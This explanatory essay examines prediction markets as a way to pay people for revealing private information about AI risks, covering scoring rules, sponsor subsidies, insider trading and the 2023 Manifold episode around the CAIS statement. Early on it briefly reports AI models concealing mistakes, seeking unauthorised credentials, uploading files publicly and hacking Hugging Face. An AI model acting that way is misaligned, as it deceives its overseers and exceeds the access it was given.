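# Prediction markets as a way to pay people for revealing information about AI risks

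## What a market on an AI risk is, and what exists today

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. The price moves as traders buy and sell, and observers can read it as a forecast. The University of Iowa has run such markets on US elections since 1988, and companies and intelligence agencies have tried them internally. In a market on an AI risk, the event is a harmful one, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. Anyone who knows something that the price does not yet reflect can profit by trading on it, so the market in effect pays people for information. Some people who worry about AI find this attractive because a handful of companies hold much of the relevant information.

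### The contract and its parts

The basic unit is the event contract, which pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) gives the example of a trader who pays 40 cents for a "yes" contract and receives $1 if the event happens. People read the 40-cent price as a 40% chance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz, in *Prediction Markets* (2004), say this reading requires traders to be indifferent to risk, which they find reasonable while stakes are small. This assumption can fail when the event would itself change how much traders value money, as a catastrophe would.

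Lab L is an invented company that trains advanced AI models. The Lab L contract pays $1 if a named official source confirms a serious AI incident there by 31 December 2027. If the contract trades at 10 cents, a buyer risks 10 cents to gain 90, and the person on the other side risks 90 cents to gain 10. The resolution is the decision about whether the event happened. The resolution source is the person, body or document that determines it, such as a regulator's public register of incidents.

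This contract pays only if an official source confirms a serious incident, so buyers lose if L has one and keeps it quiet until 2028. The 10-cent price reflects the chance that something goes wrong and that the source learns of it and confirms it in time. Exchanges accept this gap between incidents and confirmations because a contract that nobody can settle is worse. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that traders in 2003 could bet on whether anyone would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq by a certain date, but not on whether the weapons were there. Even careful wording can leave room for dispute. In 1994 the Iowa market listed contracts on how many US Senate seats each party would win, and the day after the election a Democratic senator switched to the Republican Party.

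Traders also need someone to trade with, and a sponsor, meaning whoever pays to have a question answered, can pay for that. Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a proposal from a group interested in the economic effects of AI, describes two ways. The sponsor can put its own money on both sides of the contract, so that newcomers always find a counterparty, though it may lose some of that money. Or it can reward traders who post offers close to the current price, as Polymarket, one of the two largest platforms, already does. Either way, traders risk their own money, unlike experts who are paid a fee to answer a survey.

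### Who knows what

Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders can't look up, such as the result of a safety test, a near miss that a colleague caught, or a security gap that is still open. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of leading AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies had substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, how good their safeguards were and how large the various risks were. They also wrote that the companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society.

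In September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, sought credentials they had no authority to use and uploaded files to the public internet. If a contract like Lab L's had been trading on OpenAI in those months, a staff member who had read the internal reports would have had a large advantage over other traders.

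Outside researchers find flaws by testing products and following traces. After OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, independent researchers found more incidents of rogue agents. They say the company knew about these incidents and kept quiet, as WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports. A researcher may also find a weakness that L's own staff have missed.

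Forecasters don't need inside information. They analyse public facts better than most people do, estimating how often similar companies have had a confirmed incident, how long the regulator usually takes, and how strictly it is likely to interpret the word "serious". When a contract depends on the regulator confirming an incident by a fixed date, knowing how slowly the regulator works could be worth as much as knowing something about the AI.

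### Three jobs for one price

According to Wolfers and Zitzewitz, prediction markets are powerful because they reward people for revealing what they truly believe, reward research, and combine opinions into one number. Considering these functions separately is useful for AI risks, since a market can perform one of them well and fail at the others.

Prediction markets have the best record at combining opinions about public information. In the final week before four US presidential elections, the Iowa market missed the parties' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the last Gallup poll. *Prediction Markets in Theory and Practice* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) shows that in one standard model, where each trader maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth. If two equally rich traders put the chance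 of a confirmed incident at L at 5% and 15%, the contract trades at 10 cents. If the more worried trader has three times as much money as the other, it trades at 12.5 cents. Knowledge therefore affects the price only to the extent that knowledgeable people have money and choose to bet it.

Drawing out private information is harder, and it is easy to confuse with spreading information that has already leaked. In July 2003, critics forced DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to drop a planned market on geopolitical risks. The betting exchange Tradesports then listed a contract on whether the agency official John Poindexter would be out by the end of August. It traded at around 40% until one lunchtime, when reports began to cite Pentagon insiders who expected him to resign. The price reached about 80% within minutes, hours before most people had heard the news. The traders spread the leak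 quickly, but the insiders had evidently talked to someone already, and nothing in the story shows that the market caused the leak.

Insiders can also scare off everyone else. A person with no special knowledge who takes the other side of a Lab L trade may be betting against an employee who has read the incident report, and the sensible response is to stay away. Wolfers and Zitzewitz observed that markets on topics where insiders have a large advantage had typically failed, and cited contracts on the next Supreme Court retirement and the future of the papacy, which drew very little trade despite wide interest. An employee with no one to trade against earns nothing. (Whether the employee may trade at all is a separate legal question.)

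Paying for new investigation takes even more money. Suppose a researcher could spend $20,000 testing L's systems, and the tests would raise a justified estimate of the chance from 10% to 60%. Each contract bought at 10 cents would then bring an expected profit of 50 cents, so the researcher would need to buy 40,000 at that price to break even, and other traders would have to risk $36,000 on the opposite side. This calculation leaves out the cost of projects that find nothing. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also describe a theoretical limit, taken from the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. If prices already reflected everything worth knowing, nobody would pay to find anything out, so prices must stay somewhat wrong for research to be worth doing.

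### What people trade in 2026

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading prediction market platforms, exchanged $53 billion in July 2026 and $47 billion in August, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). In July 2025 they exchanged $2 billion. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, oversees Kalshi and Polymarket's newer American exchange, but not Polymarket's international one. Investors valued Kalshi at $40 billion in October and Polymarket at $21 billion in August, according to The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test*.

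Most of this money is bet on sports. Pew's category figures for July add up to about $42 billion for sports, $7.3 billion for cryptocurrency, $0.9 billion for politics and $2.8 billion for everything else. The World Cup inflated the July figures, but sports contracts and parlays (bets that combine several outcomes) still made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days to 20 November, according to UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*. The regulator, the CFTC, nonetheless says in its June proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), that it preliminarily believes event contracts provide economically useful or otherwise meaningful information.

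Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal prediction market and now runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, tried to measure how much of the trading is potentially useful. In Asterisk (2026), he went through the roughly 194,000 markets on the two platforms between January 2024 and early March 2026, removed categories such as sport, cryptocurrency prices and entertainment, and used AI tools to sort the remaining 13,500 by the kind of benefit they might bring. He counted 6,797 as potentially useful. At the time of his analysis, these drew around $466 million a month, about 2% of what Pew records for the two platforms in February and March 2026. Which markets count as useful is a matter of judgement. Schwarz sees little use in election markets, for instance, and a more generous reader would count more. But even if the true share were three times his estimate, it would be only about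 6%.

The largest useful group, 2,821 markets with $3.8 billion in volume, tracks risks, mainly wars and other geopolitical trouble. Schwarz finds real demand for these markets, since newspapers quote the odds and shipping companies and energy traders stand to gain from them. But he finds that a story must already be big before it attracts enough traders to give a useful number, so he sees evidence that markets monitor risks, but not that they detect them. In late 2021, a week before the Omicron variant arrived and German COVID cases surged, traders on Kalshi put the chance of such a surge at 3%. Kalshi's COVID markets of that period averaged just $8,000 each. An unreported near miss at L is not yet a big story, so by this reasoning a market on it would attract too few traders to give a useful number.

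Schwarz counts dozens of AI markets, with about $25 million in volume, on which lab will have the top model on a given date. He doubts that anyone could base a decision on them. Kalshi, for example, settles its weekly market on the best AI using a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. The Information reported that bets on the latest OpenAI model alone reached nearly $10 million in a single week.

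Questions about AI harm attract far less trading. Manifold, where people trade a play currency called mana, hosts a number of them. Its *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, on an incident causing over $100 million in damage in 2026, stood at 25% after 26 traders had exchanged about 3,000 mana, the amount three new users get to start with. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* had seven traders, and its broader question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* or 100 deaths, had 71. The forum list *AI Doom Markets*, which also covers human extinction, notes that many of its entries have little money traded on them. In Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, a trader complained that the criteria were too strict for anything ever to count.

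In one comparison that Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe, play-money and real-money prices predicted the results of the 2003 American football season about equally well. Those predictions were about games that everyone can watch. Mana may be enough to get a hobbyist to think hard about public facts, but it is hard to imagine an employee risking a career for it.

### The hope

The short 2026 forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* says markets should help the public, civil society and policymakers stay aware of what is happening inside AI labs, because markets are "a great way of aggregating public information, and also eliciting private information from ...". It suggests subsidising the most important ones. It also acknowledges that markets could leak dangerous information, and that people may behave worse if they expect leaks. In September 2026, Samuel Albanie,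 an AI researcher, asked for markets specifically on incidents at AI labs.

The post's main evidence that prices can move politics is Joe Biden's replacement as the Democratic candidate in 2024. That was among the most heavily reported stories in the world, so it supports the part of the claim about public information but provides little evidence for the part about insiders. The same is true of Schwarz's census. But the census covers markets that exist to entertain bettors, and a sponsor could in principle pay for trading on a question before it becomes news.

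Empiricrafting wants AI labs, large technology companies and philanthropists to sponsor markets on jobs and wages. Its tests for a workable contract show why harm is a harder subject. The outcome must be checkable, the data must keep appearing in the same form, no trader should be able to move the result, and people must care enough to trade. National employment statistics easily pass the first three tests. Anything that relies on one company's voluntary disclosures fails the second, which is a good reason for the Lab L contract to name an official source. A contract on an incident at a single company may fail the third, because one person might be able to cause the incident. Empiricrafting says it does not know how much sponsorship such a market would need before its price was informative.

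## How a trade pays someone for what they know

Suppose a sponsor wants to know how likely the regulator is to confirm a serious incident at L, and an employee there has read a relevant internal report. The sponsor could offer to pay the employee for an estimate of the probability. The hard part is setting the payment so that the employee expects to earn the most by giving an honest estimate.

The obvious payment formula can reward an employee for misreporting their beliefs. If the sponsor pays $10,000 times the probability the employee gave to whichever outcome occurs, an employee who believes an event has a 40% chance of happening expects $5,200 from reporting 40% but $6,000 from reporting 0%.

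### A payment that rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting their true probability. The economist Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, credits the first of the two best-known rules, the quadratic, to Brier in 1950 and the second, the logarithmic, to Good in 1952. Under the logarithmic rule, an employee who reports a probability r receives

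a + b × ln(r) if the source confirms an incident, and

a + b × ln(1 − r) if it does not.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and b sets the size of the stakes. The fixed sum a offsets the logarithms, which are negative, and doesn't affect what the employee should report. If the employee believes the chance is q, the expected payment is a + b × [q ln(r) + (1 − q) ln(1 − r)]. Raising r changes this amount at the rate b × [q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r)], which is positive while r is below q, zero at q and negative above it, so the best report is q. If b is $10,000 and the employee believes the chance is 40%, reporting 20% lowers the expected payment by $1,047, and reporting 60% lowers it by $811.

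The proof assumes that a trader cares only about expected money and values each dollar equally in every outcome. The second assumption fails for an employee who holds a lot of L's stock. Money is worth more to them if an incident lowers the share price, so they have a reason to overstate the risk, much as people buy insurance at worse than fair odds.

### From one forecaster to a market

Ten people asked separately will give ten numbers, and Hanson found the research on merging such numbers mostly discouraging. His alternative, the market scoring rule, keeps a single public probability that anyone may replace. Whoever replaces it receives the score of the new number minus the score of the old one. In the logarithmic version, someone who moves the probability from p to r gets

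b × ln(r/p) if the event happens, and

b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it does not.

Nobody can change the earlier report p, so an honest r is still the trader's best choice, as Chen and Vaughan (2010) explain in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*. One of the two amounts is always a loss, which the trader deposits in advance.

This doesn't yet look like a market, but Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that it is equivalent to a program that buys and sells event contracts. Let y be the number of "yes" contracts outstanding and n the number of "no" contracts. The program tracks a cost function,

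C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of the next sliver of a "yes" contract is the slope of C,

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

The "yes" and "no" prices always lie between $0 and $1 and add up to $1. Here, b is the liquidity parameter, which sets how much money it takes to move the price.

Suppose the sponsor of the Lab L contract sets b at $10,000 and opens the price at 5 cents by starting n at 29,444 above y. To raise the price to 40 cents, a trader must buy just under 25,390 "yes" contracts. The first costs 5 cents and the last 40, and the whole purchase costs $4,595, or about 18 cents per contract. With b at $100,000, the same move would take ten times as many contracts and ten times the money.

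### What a piece of news is worth

A trader who believes q does best to move the price to q and stop. Weighting the two payments by q and 1 − q gives

expected profit = b × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the trader's belief matches the price and grows as the two move further apart. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) describes this as a well-known property of Hanson's rule.

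Suppose the employee who read L's internal report puts the chance of official confirmation at 40%, while a colleague who has watched L fix the problem puts it at 1%. Both see a market price of 5%.

| Trade | Regulator confirms | Regulator does not | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the price from 5% to 40% | +$20,794 | −$4,595 | +$5,561 |
| Lower the price from 5% to 1% | −$16,094 | +$412 | +$247 |

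Here, bad news pays more than twenty times as much as good news. The colleague also has to deposit $16,094, possibly for a year, to earn an expected $247. If the deposit is held for a year, a savings account that pays more than about 1.5% would earn more. A contract that opens at a low price therefore rewards warnings much better than reassurance. Very small probabilities raise further problems.

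These profits are calculated from the trader's own estimate. If the correct probability was 5%, the employee who pushed the price to 40% loses $3,326 on average. A trader can expect to profit only from a difference between their estimate and the current price, so a second employee who has read the same report and arrives when the price is already 40% earns nothing.

Few employees will want to risk $4,595, but they can buy less. With $1,000, the same employee could raise the price to 14% and expect to make $3,530, well over half of the full profit. Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015) proved in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* that under the logarithmic rule, in a simple market like this one, traders who share a belief move the price as far as one trader with their combined budget would. Five colleagues with $1,000 each could therefore raise it to 40%. These results assume that traders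 don't expect to trade again. Those who do may earn more by waiting, a problem that *When should an expert make a prediction?* (2016) analyzes.

### What the sponsor pays

The sponsor covers the traders' combined profit, which is easy to work out because each trader settles with the one before. Suppose a sceptic lowers the price from 40% to 15%, and the regulator then confirms an incident. The employee still collects $20,794, with $9,808 coming from the sceptic and $10,986 from the sponsor. If the regulator confirms nothing, the sponsor gains $1,112.

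The sponsor's loss depends only on the opening and closing prices of the outcome that occurs, however many people trade in between. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on automated market makers, gives the loss as b × ln(closing price / opening price). The worst case for the Lab L sponsor is that traders push the price almost to 100% and the regulator confirms an incident. The sponsor then loses $10,000 × ln(1/0.05), or $29,957.

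The average loss is much lower. If 5% is a fair opening estimate and traders always become certain of the right answer, the sponsor loses $1,985 on average, which is b times the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the opening price. Opening at 50% would cap the loss at $6,931, but the sponsor would lose that full amount if traders became certain of either answer. A sponsor that opens at its honest estimate therefore expects to lose the least, but it needs a larger reserve than if it opened at 50%.

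Choosing b is harder. A sponsor who sets it at $100 can lose at most $300, but the employee's expected profit falls to $56, which is hardly enough to justify opening an account. Devanur and colleagues describe the choice as depending more on judgment than on formal method.

### Why a market without a sponsor may stay empty

On an ordinary exchange, another trader has to lose what the employee wins. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed in 1982 why there may be no such trader. Their no-trade theorem is, roughly, that rational people who start with the same beliefs and have already insured themselves against their risks have no reason to trade on private information alone, because any offer to trade suggests that the other side knows more.

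Hanson considers an extreme case where one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing about it. A standard market can't obtain that person's information. An employee holding the only copy of an incident report is close to this case. Real exchanges do attract a lot of trading, which Hanson attributes to widespread irrationality or to people using bets to show off their expertise. Neither is likely to attract much trading to a contract on a regulator's incident register. A subsidised program can still obtain the information because it always quotes a price and its sponsor has agreed to lose money.

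Grossman and Stiglitz argued that research pays only while prices are somewhat wrong. If so, someone has to lose money to the researchers, and on busy exchanges it is the people who trade for fun or on a hunch. According to *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, these people can push prices away from the truth, but without them informed trading earns less, and traders stop collecting information.

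A sponsor can take the place of those losers, but it needs a large reserve. For example, the researcher's $20,000 of tests might have a one-in-ten chance of finding the flaw, which would raise the estimate for L from 10% to 60%. A clean result would lower it to 4.4%. The researcher's expected trading profit is then about 9.4% of b, so b must be about $212,000 to cover the cost of the tests. The sponsor would lose $20,000 on average, the same as it would cost to hire the researcher, but it would have to hold $489,000 in reserve to cover the worst case.

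Hiring is clearly simpler than running a market if the sponsor knows whom to hire. The case for a market is that the sponsor doesn't have to know, an advantage that *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) calls under-discussed. This could be very valuable for finding a weakness that L's own staff have missed.

### Who supplies the accuracy on Polymarket

Polymarket's records show who profits when many traders are uninformed. In a 2026 working paper, Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues studied 1.72 million accounts, 98,906 events and about $13.76 billion in trading between 2023 and 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. To separate skill from luck, they compared the direction of each account's trades with what random trading would have produced, LeCompte explains in *Wisdom of a Few?*. They classed 3.1% of accounts as skilled.

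These accounts are mainly responsible for making prices accurate. Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that their trades predict both later prices and final outcomes, and that they react to news as it arrives. The majority of accounts generate most of the volume without improving accuracy, and their losses fund the skilled few. In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, the law professors Macey and Enriques (2026) see this as the purest observed example of Grossman and Stiglitz's theory.

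It is less certain whether the skill lasts. Only 44% of the skilled accounts still counted as skilled when the researchers tested them on new data. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, who studied 588 million Polymarket trades, also found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. But they found only modest persistence from month to month, and they warn that even this may come from how the sample was selected. In both studies a few accounts take a large share of the money, but the evidence that the same few people are reliably better informed is weaker.

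The skilled accounts also don't look much like L's employee. They trade in 78 markets on average, and Macey and Enriques report that their edge comes from analysing public data faster or better, spotting inconsistent prices across related contracts and betting against the crowd's biases. Likely insiders make up a much smaller group. People who trade this way go where others are losing money. The Lab L contract would have few casual bettors, so the sponsor itself would have to lose money to attract these traders.

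### When nobody knows the whole story

So far the employee has known enough to act alone. But often one person knows about an incident, another knows that the regulator has heard of it, and a third knows how fast the regulator is moving. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) used AI models as traders to test whether a market can combine these pieces of information.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, in four set-ups of rising difficulty. In each market, three agents started with £1,000 each and took turns trading with a program that ran Hanson's rule. The contract paid out if an imaginary company's profits exceeded a target, which depended on three yes-or-no facts. Each agent knew some of the facts, and together they always knew enough to determine whether the contract would pay out. Theory predicts that with perfectly rational traders, the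 price would reach the contract's true value in all four set-ups.

In the two easier set-ups, the median market ended with the correct outcome priced at nearly 100%. In the third, the contract paid only if all three facts were "yes", just as the Lab L contract depends on several things all being true. All three were "yes", but the median market ended at 73%. In the hardest set-up, each agent knew two of the three facts and could find the answer only by working out why the others had not moved the price. The median market there ended at 50%, no better than chance.

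Stronger models helped up to a point. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models brought the price within 10 points of the truth in every market in the second set-up, up from 69% in January, and in 51% of markets in the third. In the hardest set-up they did so in only 17%, slightly fewer than the January models. But the share of markets that ended with the wrong answer priced as almost certain fell from 30% to 10%, while the share that ended near 50% rose from 38% to 66%.

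Letting the agents post public comments or giving them more rounds made no detectable difference in the January markets. Telling them what had happened in earlier markets also made no detectable difference in a further 1,728 markets. In theory, agents in all three positions should have profited on average, but those who traded first and second lost about £58 and £100, while those who traded third made about £20. So a correct payment formula doesn't guarantee that people with useful facts will profit from them, because they also have to interpret one another's trades. Galanis notes that human subjects in comparable experiments also rarely manage more than two steps of this kind of reasoning.

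### Proposals to subsidise AI markets

Experiments can help a sponsor choose between using Hanson's program and paying people to trade on an ordinary exchange. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which markets run on Hanson's rule were more accurate than markets where traders matched one another's offers. Polymarket and Kalshi, which have the audience, use offer matching, and current proposals mostly build on that.

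Empiricrafting argues that a thin market stays thin because its noisy prices and wide gaps between buying and selling offers keep away the traders who would improve it. Early subsidies are meant to attract those traders, after which the market might sustain itself. That is plausible for markets on wages and jobs, which millions of people care about, but less plausible for markets on incidents at one company, where the most likely outcome in any month is that nothing happens. L also has little reason to subsidize such a market, since it would pay L's own staff to reveal L's accidents.

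A Polymarket trader estimated that $55,000 would fund rewards of $30 a day to people who post offers on each of ten AI markets for six months. At the time, Polymarket was paying $5 a day on whether AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The trader, who disclosed that they stood to gain from higher rewards, argued that posting offers on AI questions carries little risk because the odds seldom change much from day to day. This may be true of slow questions about technical progress, but news of an incident arrives all at once. Someone who posted offers as deep as those of the Lab L program would lose an expected $5,561 to a single employee with a report in hand, which is about what the trader's plan would pay per market over six months.

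Running ten contracts like Lab L's on Hanson's rule would require a reserve of about $300,000. The average cost would be at most about $20,000 if 5% was a fair opening price for each. For comparison, a Metaculus employee commenting on Empiricrafting's proposal put the prize pool of Metaculus's forecasting tournament on labour automation at $35,000.

It is uncertain whether the extra trading would improve accuracy. In an analysis in Asterisk, Schwarz found that among markets lasting at least 90 days, as the Lab L contract would, those with more volume were more accurate. He found no significant relationship for shorter markets. The result for longer markets is a correlation, and it may partly reflect the kinds of question that attract heavy trading.

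A sponsor also can't choose what kind of knowledge it pays for. Suppose nobody trades on the Lab L contract until the regulator publishes its confirmation. A bot that checks the register every second then buys until the price reaches 99%, and collects $29,857 of the sponsor's money for news that is already public. To avoid this, the sponsor would have to close trading before each publication, which it can do only if the regulator publishes on a schedule.

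## What a price reveals and what traders keep hidden

Suppose the employee who read L's incident report buys until the Lab L contract costs 40 cents. The sponsor now has a better probability, but not the report. It can't tell from the price which system failed, whether the fault is still there or how to fix it. A price of 40 cents could reflect a 40% chance of a serious incident that the regulator is certain to confirm by the deadline, or a far more dangerous 80% chance of one that the regulator has only an even chance of confirming by then.

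Keeping the evidence private can also make the probability wrong. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an abstract example that is easy to adapt to L. Suppose data has left L's servers and there are three equally likely explanations: the model sent it out, a hacker stole it, or an engineer misconfigured a server. One employee has ruled out the hacker and another has ruled out the misconfiguration, so each puts the chance that the model did it at 50%. If they compared evidence, they would know that it did. If they see only each other's probabilities, their final estimate depends on what each assumes about the other's evidence. If each assumes the other has ruled out the same explanation, both stay at 50%. If they are unsure how much their evidence overlaps, they end up between 50% and 100%, at about 69% in one version of the example.

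The same problem has appeared in the laboratory. In an experiment by Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer (2009), which Osipov and Osipov describe, participants traded on the order in which three genes activate one another. When each person's clues were private, the market failed to combine them in half the cases. When all the clues were public, the final price matched the correct probability every time.

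### The AI statement market of May 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were among those who signed it. Traders on Manifold found out more than a week before the public did. Manifold Markets later published an account based partly on interviews with those traders.

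On 20 May a user called Quinesweeper, who knew about the statement, opened three markets on whether another well-recognised letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. The May market started at 50%, and traders who saw no sign of a statement soon pushed it down to 10%. A well-known user, Firstuserhere, kept buying "yes" in bets of about 300 mana, worth $3, and others kept pushing the price back down. When Quinesweeper started buying too, a few traders suspected inside information. Others feared that this new user planned to resolve the market dishonestly, and Manifold had to promise to correct a false resolution.

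CAIS privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market, and Quinesweeper sold the shares. On 23 May a user called Hyperion, who had seen the letter, the list of signatories and the release date, told two others, and all three bought heavily. The market began to trend on the site. Quinesweeper then took it off the public listings, hid some comments and changed username, which made people more curious.

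Firstuserhere had begun with only a suspicion, then noticed former colleagues among the buyers and asked them privately. After learning the planned release date, Firstuserhere stopped commenting but kept buying. A few insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying shares cheaply. Hyperion's group pasted a block of joke text into the comments, other users copied it, and memes followed. Some traders began to think there was no statement and people were buying "yes" for fun.

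Jack, the site's top trader, saw through the jokes but still lost mana. Jack was 95% sure that someone had inside information, but noticed that Firstuserhere was paying up to 90% in the June and July markets and, until the last few days, only 30–40% in the May market. Jack concluded that the date was still uncertain, put the chance for May at 55%, and bought "no" for May and "yes" for the later months. Jack's gains in the later markets covered only part of the loss on May. Another trader, Mira, did better by confronting Firstuserhere in private and then spending more than 150,000 mana (about $1,500) on "yes".

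On the last morning the price was still only 59%. Katja Grace, a writer on AI who had signed the statement and heard a rumour about the release time, stayed up refreshing the page. She saw the statement go live and bought until the price reached 92%. CAIS announced it on Twitter 24 minutes later.

People who watched closely could work out that a statement was probably coming, and Manifold Markets reports that several outsiders did. But someone who saw only the price would have known much less, because these people learned much of this from recognising who was buying, and Mira and Firstuserhere learned the most from private conversations.

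It is hard to find anyone who made a better decision because of the market. In its account, Manifold suggests that a low probability might have prompted someone to write a statement, but acknowledges that this didn't apply here because the market's creator already knew one was under way. Manifold also proposes questions that might have helped more, such as whether a statement would lead to discussion in the US government.

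Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, objected that the market created an unnecessary risk that the statement would leak to the press before CAIS had a press release ready. He thought the market might improve forecasts of whether a letter would appear but leave the public worse informed overall. A determined trader could have found the statement, because Google had indexed it by mistake.

Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets, and that CAIS had never contacted it directly. It also argued that deleting a market would attract attention. It apologised for any stress and said it would probably continue not to delete such markets, though its team had not fully discussed it.

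Hendrycks has the better argument, since CAIS was going to publish the statement within days and the public gained little from hearing early. That argument doesn't apply to an incident that L intends to hide for good. The episode is better evidence of how insiders trade than of whether leaks do good. It also suggests that very small rewards can get people to leak a secret when doing so carries little personal risk, though few of L's employees would be in that position.

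### Waiting and bluffing

The pact to stay below 55% made sense because traders profit from other people's mistakes only until those people notice them. Suppose a sceptic would push the Lab L price back to 5% after a modest rise, but would take a jump to 40% as proof that somebody knows something. With the liquidity parameter b still at $10,000, the employee's expected profit is $5,561 from moving the price straight to 40%, and $10,075 from stopping at 20%, letting the sceptic push the price back to 5%, and then buying up to 40%.

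Under Hanson's rule, people who trade only once do best by trading honestly. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) studied what happens when people can trade more than once. They define bluffing as betting against one's own information to deceive later traders and then profiting from their mistakes. Whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the traders' pieces of information are related.

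Sometimes traders' pieces of information overlap. Suppose a contract pays if L's model has a certain flaw, and two testers have each run a separate test that is right 80% of the time. Their results will usually agree, so whoever trades first takes some of the profit the other could have made. Chen and colleagues prove that in cases like this, where the fact is already settled and each trader has an independent clue to it, the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly and as soon as they can.

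At other times each piece of information is worth more once the other is known. Suppose a contract pays only if L's incident was serious and L has told the regulator. An engineer knows whether the first is true, and a lawyer knows whether the second is. If each has an even chance and the two are independent, the price should open at 25%. An engineer who knows that the incident was serious can raise the price to 50% now, or wait and, if the lawyer's trade raises it to 50%, raise it from there to 100%.

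| What the two people know | Expected profit from trading first | Expected profit from trading second |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests for the same flaw, opening price 50% | $1,927 | $1,265 |
| Two separate conditions, opening price 25% | $1,438 | $3,466 |

The lawyer has the same reason to wait, so both may sit on what they know for months.

An engineer who knows that the incident was minor can also bluff by buying as if it were serious. This raises the price to 50% and loses the engineer $4,055 for certain. But if the lawyer knows that L has told the regulator, the lawyer buys too, and the engineer can then sell until the price falls to zero. Chen and colleagues work out an equilibrium for a simple version of this game, in which the first trader can only be honest or pretend to have good news. With even chances, an engineer who knows that the incident was minor bluffs a third of the time. The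 lawyer therefore stops buying when the price reaches 75%, even though 100% would be right if the engineer were honest. Bluffing and honesty then earn the engineer the same expected profit, $2,877.

If traders with independent information can always trade again, there is no equilibrium in which they reveal all of it after a fixed number of trades. Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the gains and losses on later trades by a constant factor, and prove that the price then approaches the fully informed one exponentially fast. But they assume that traders learn nothing new after the market opens, so the remedy suits the Lab L contract poorly, since employees may learn of incidents later. If the sponsor cut the stakes by 2% a week, an employee who learned of an incident in the ninth month would trade for less than half the original reward.

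### When the price ends up right

Traders can delay revealing what they know without making the final price wrong. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) showed this for a broad class of contracts that he calls separable. As the close of trading approaches, their price converges in every equilibrium to the value the traders would reach by pooling their information.

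The proof uses a hypothetical outsider who sees every trade and knows every trader's strategy. As trades accumulate, the outsider's beliefs must settle. If they settled while the contract's value was still uncertain, at least one trader would know enough to expect a profit from correcting the price, and that profit would not vanish as the market neared its close. In equilibrium, no trader would keep passing up such a profit.

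Some contracts are not separable. Suppose a contract pays $1 if two claims are both true or both false, and one trader knows whether the first is true while another knows whether the second is. If all four combinations are equally likely, each trader still sees a 50% chance of payment, whatever they know. Neither has a reason to trade, although together they know the answer. A contract that pays only when several conditions all hold is separable, so the Lab L contract qualifies as long as somebody knows about each condition.

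That is encouraging, but the theorem guarantees a correct price only by the close of trading, which for the Lab L contract is the end of 2027. A warning in the last week of December is much less useful than one in March. The Manifold price reached 92% only after the statement was online.

Collusion may also break the result. In a version of the model with a fixed number of trading rounds, Ostrovsky could not rule out that two fully informed traders keep the price wrong, each ready to correct it if the other stops cooperating. The Manifold insiders' pact looks similar. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found, both in theory and in an experiment, that convergence can also fail when traders have only vague beliefs about the probabilities and dislike betting on vague odds. Most people's beliefs about AI incidents are vague. Galanis's later markets with AI traders often failed to reach the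 right price even when the contract was separable.

### Trading first and publishing afterwards

Some short sellers in the stock market have a strong reason to reveal their evidence. They borrow a company's shares and sell them, publish a report on what is wrong with the company, and buy the shares back once the price has fallen.

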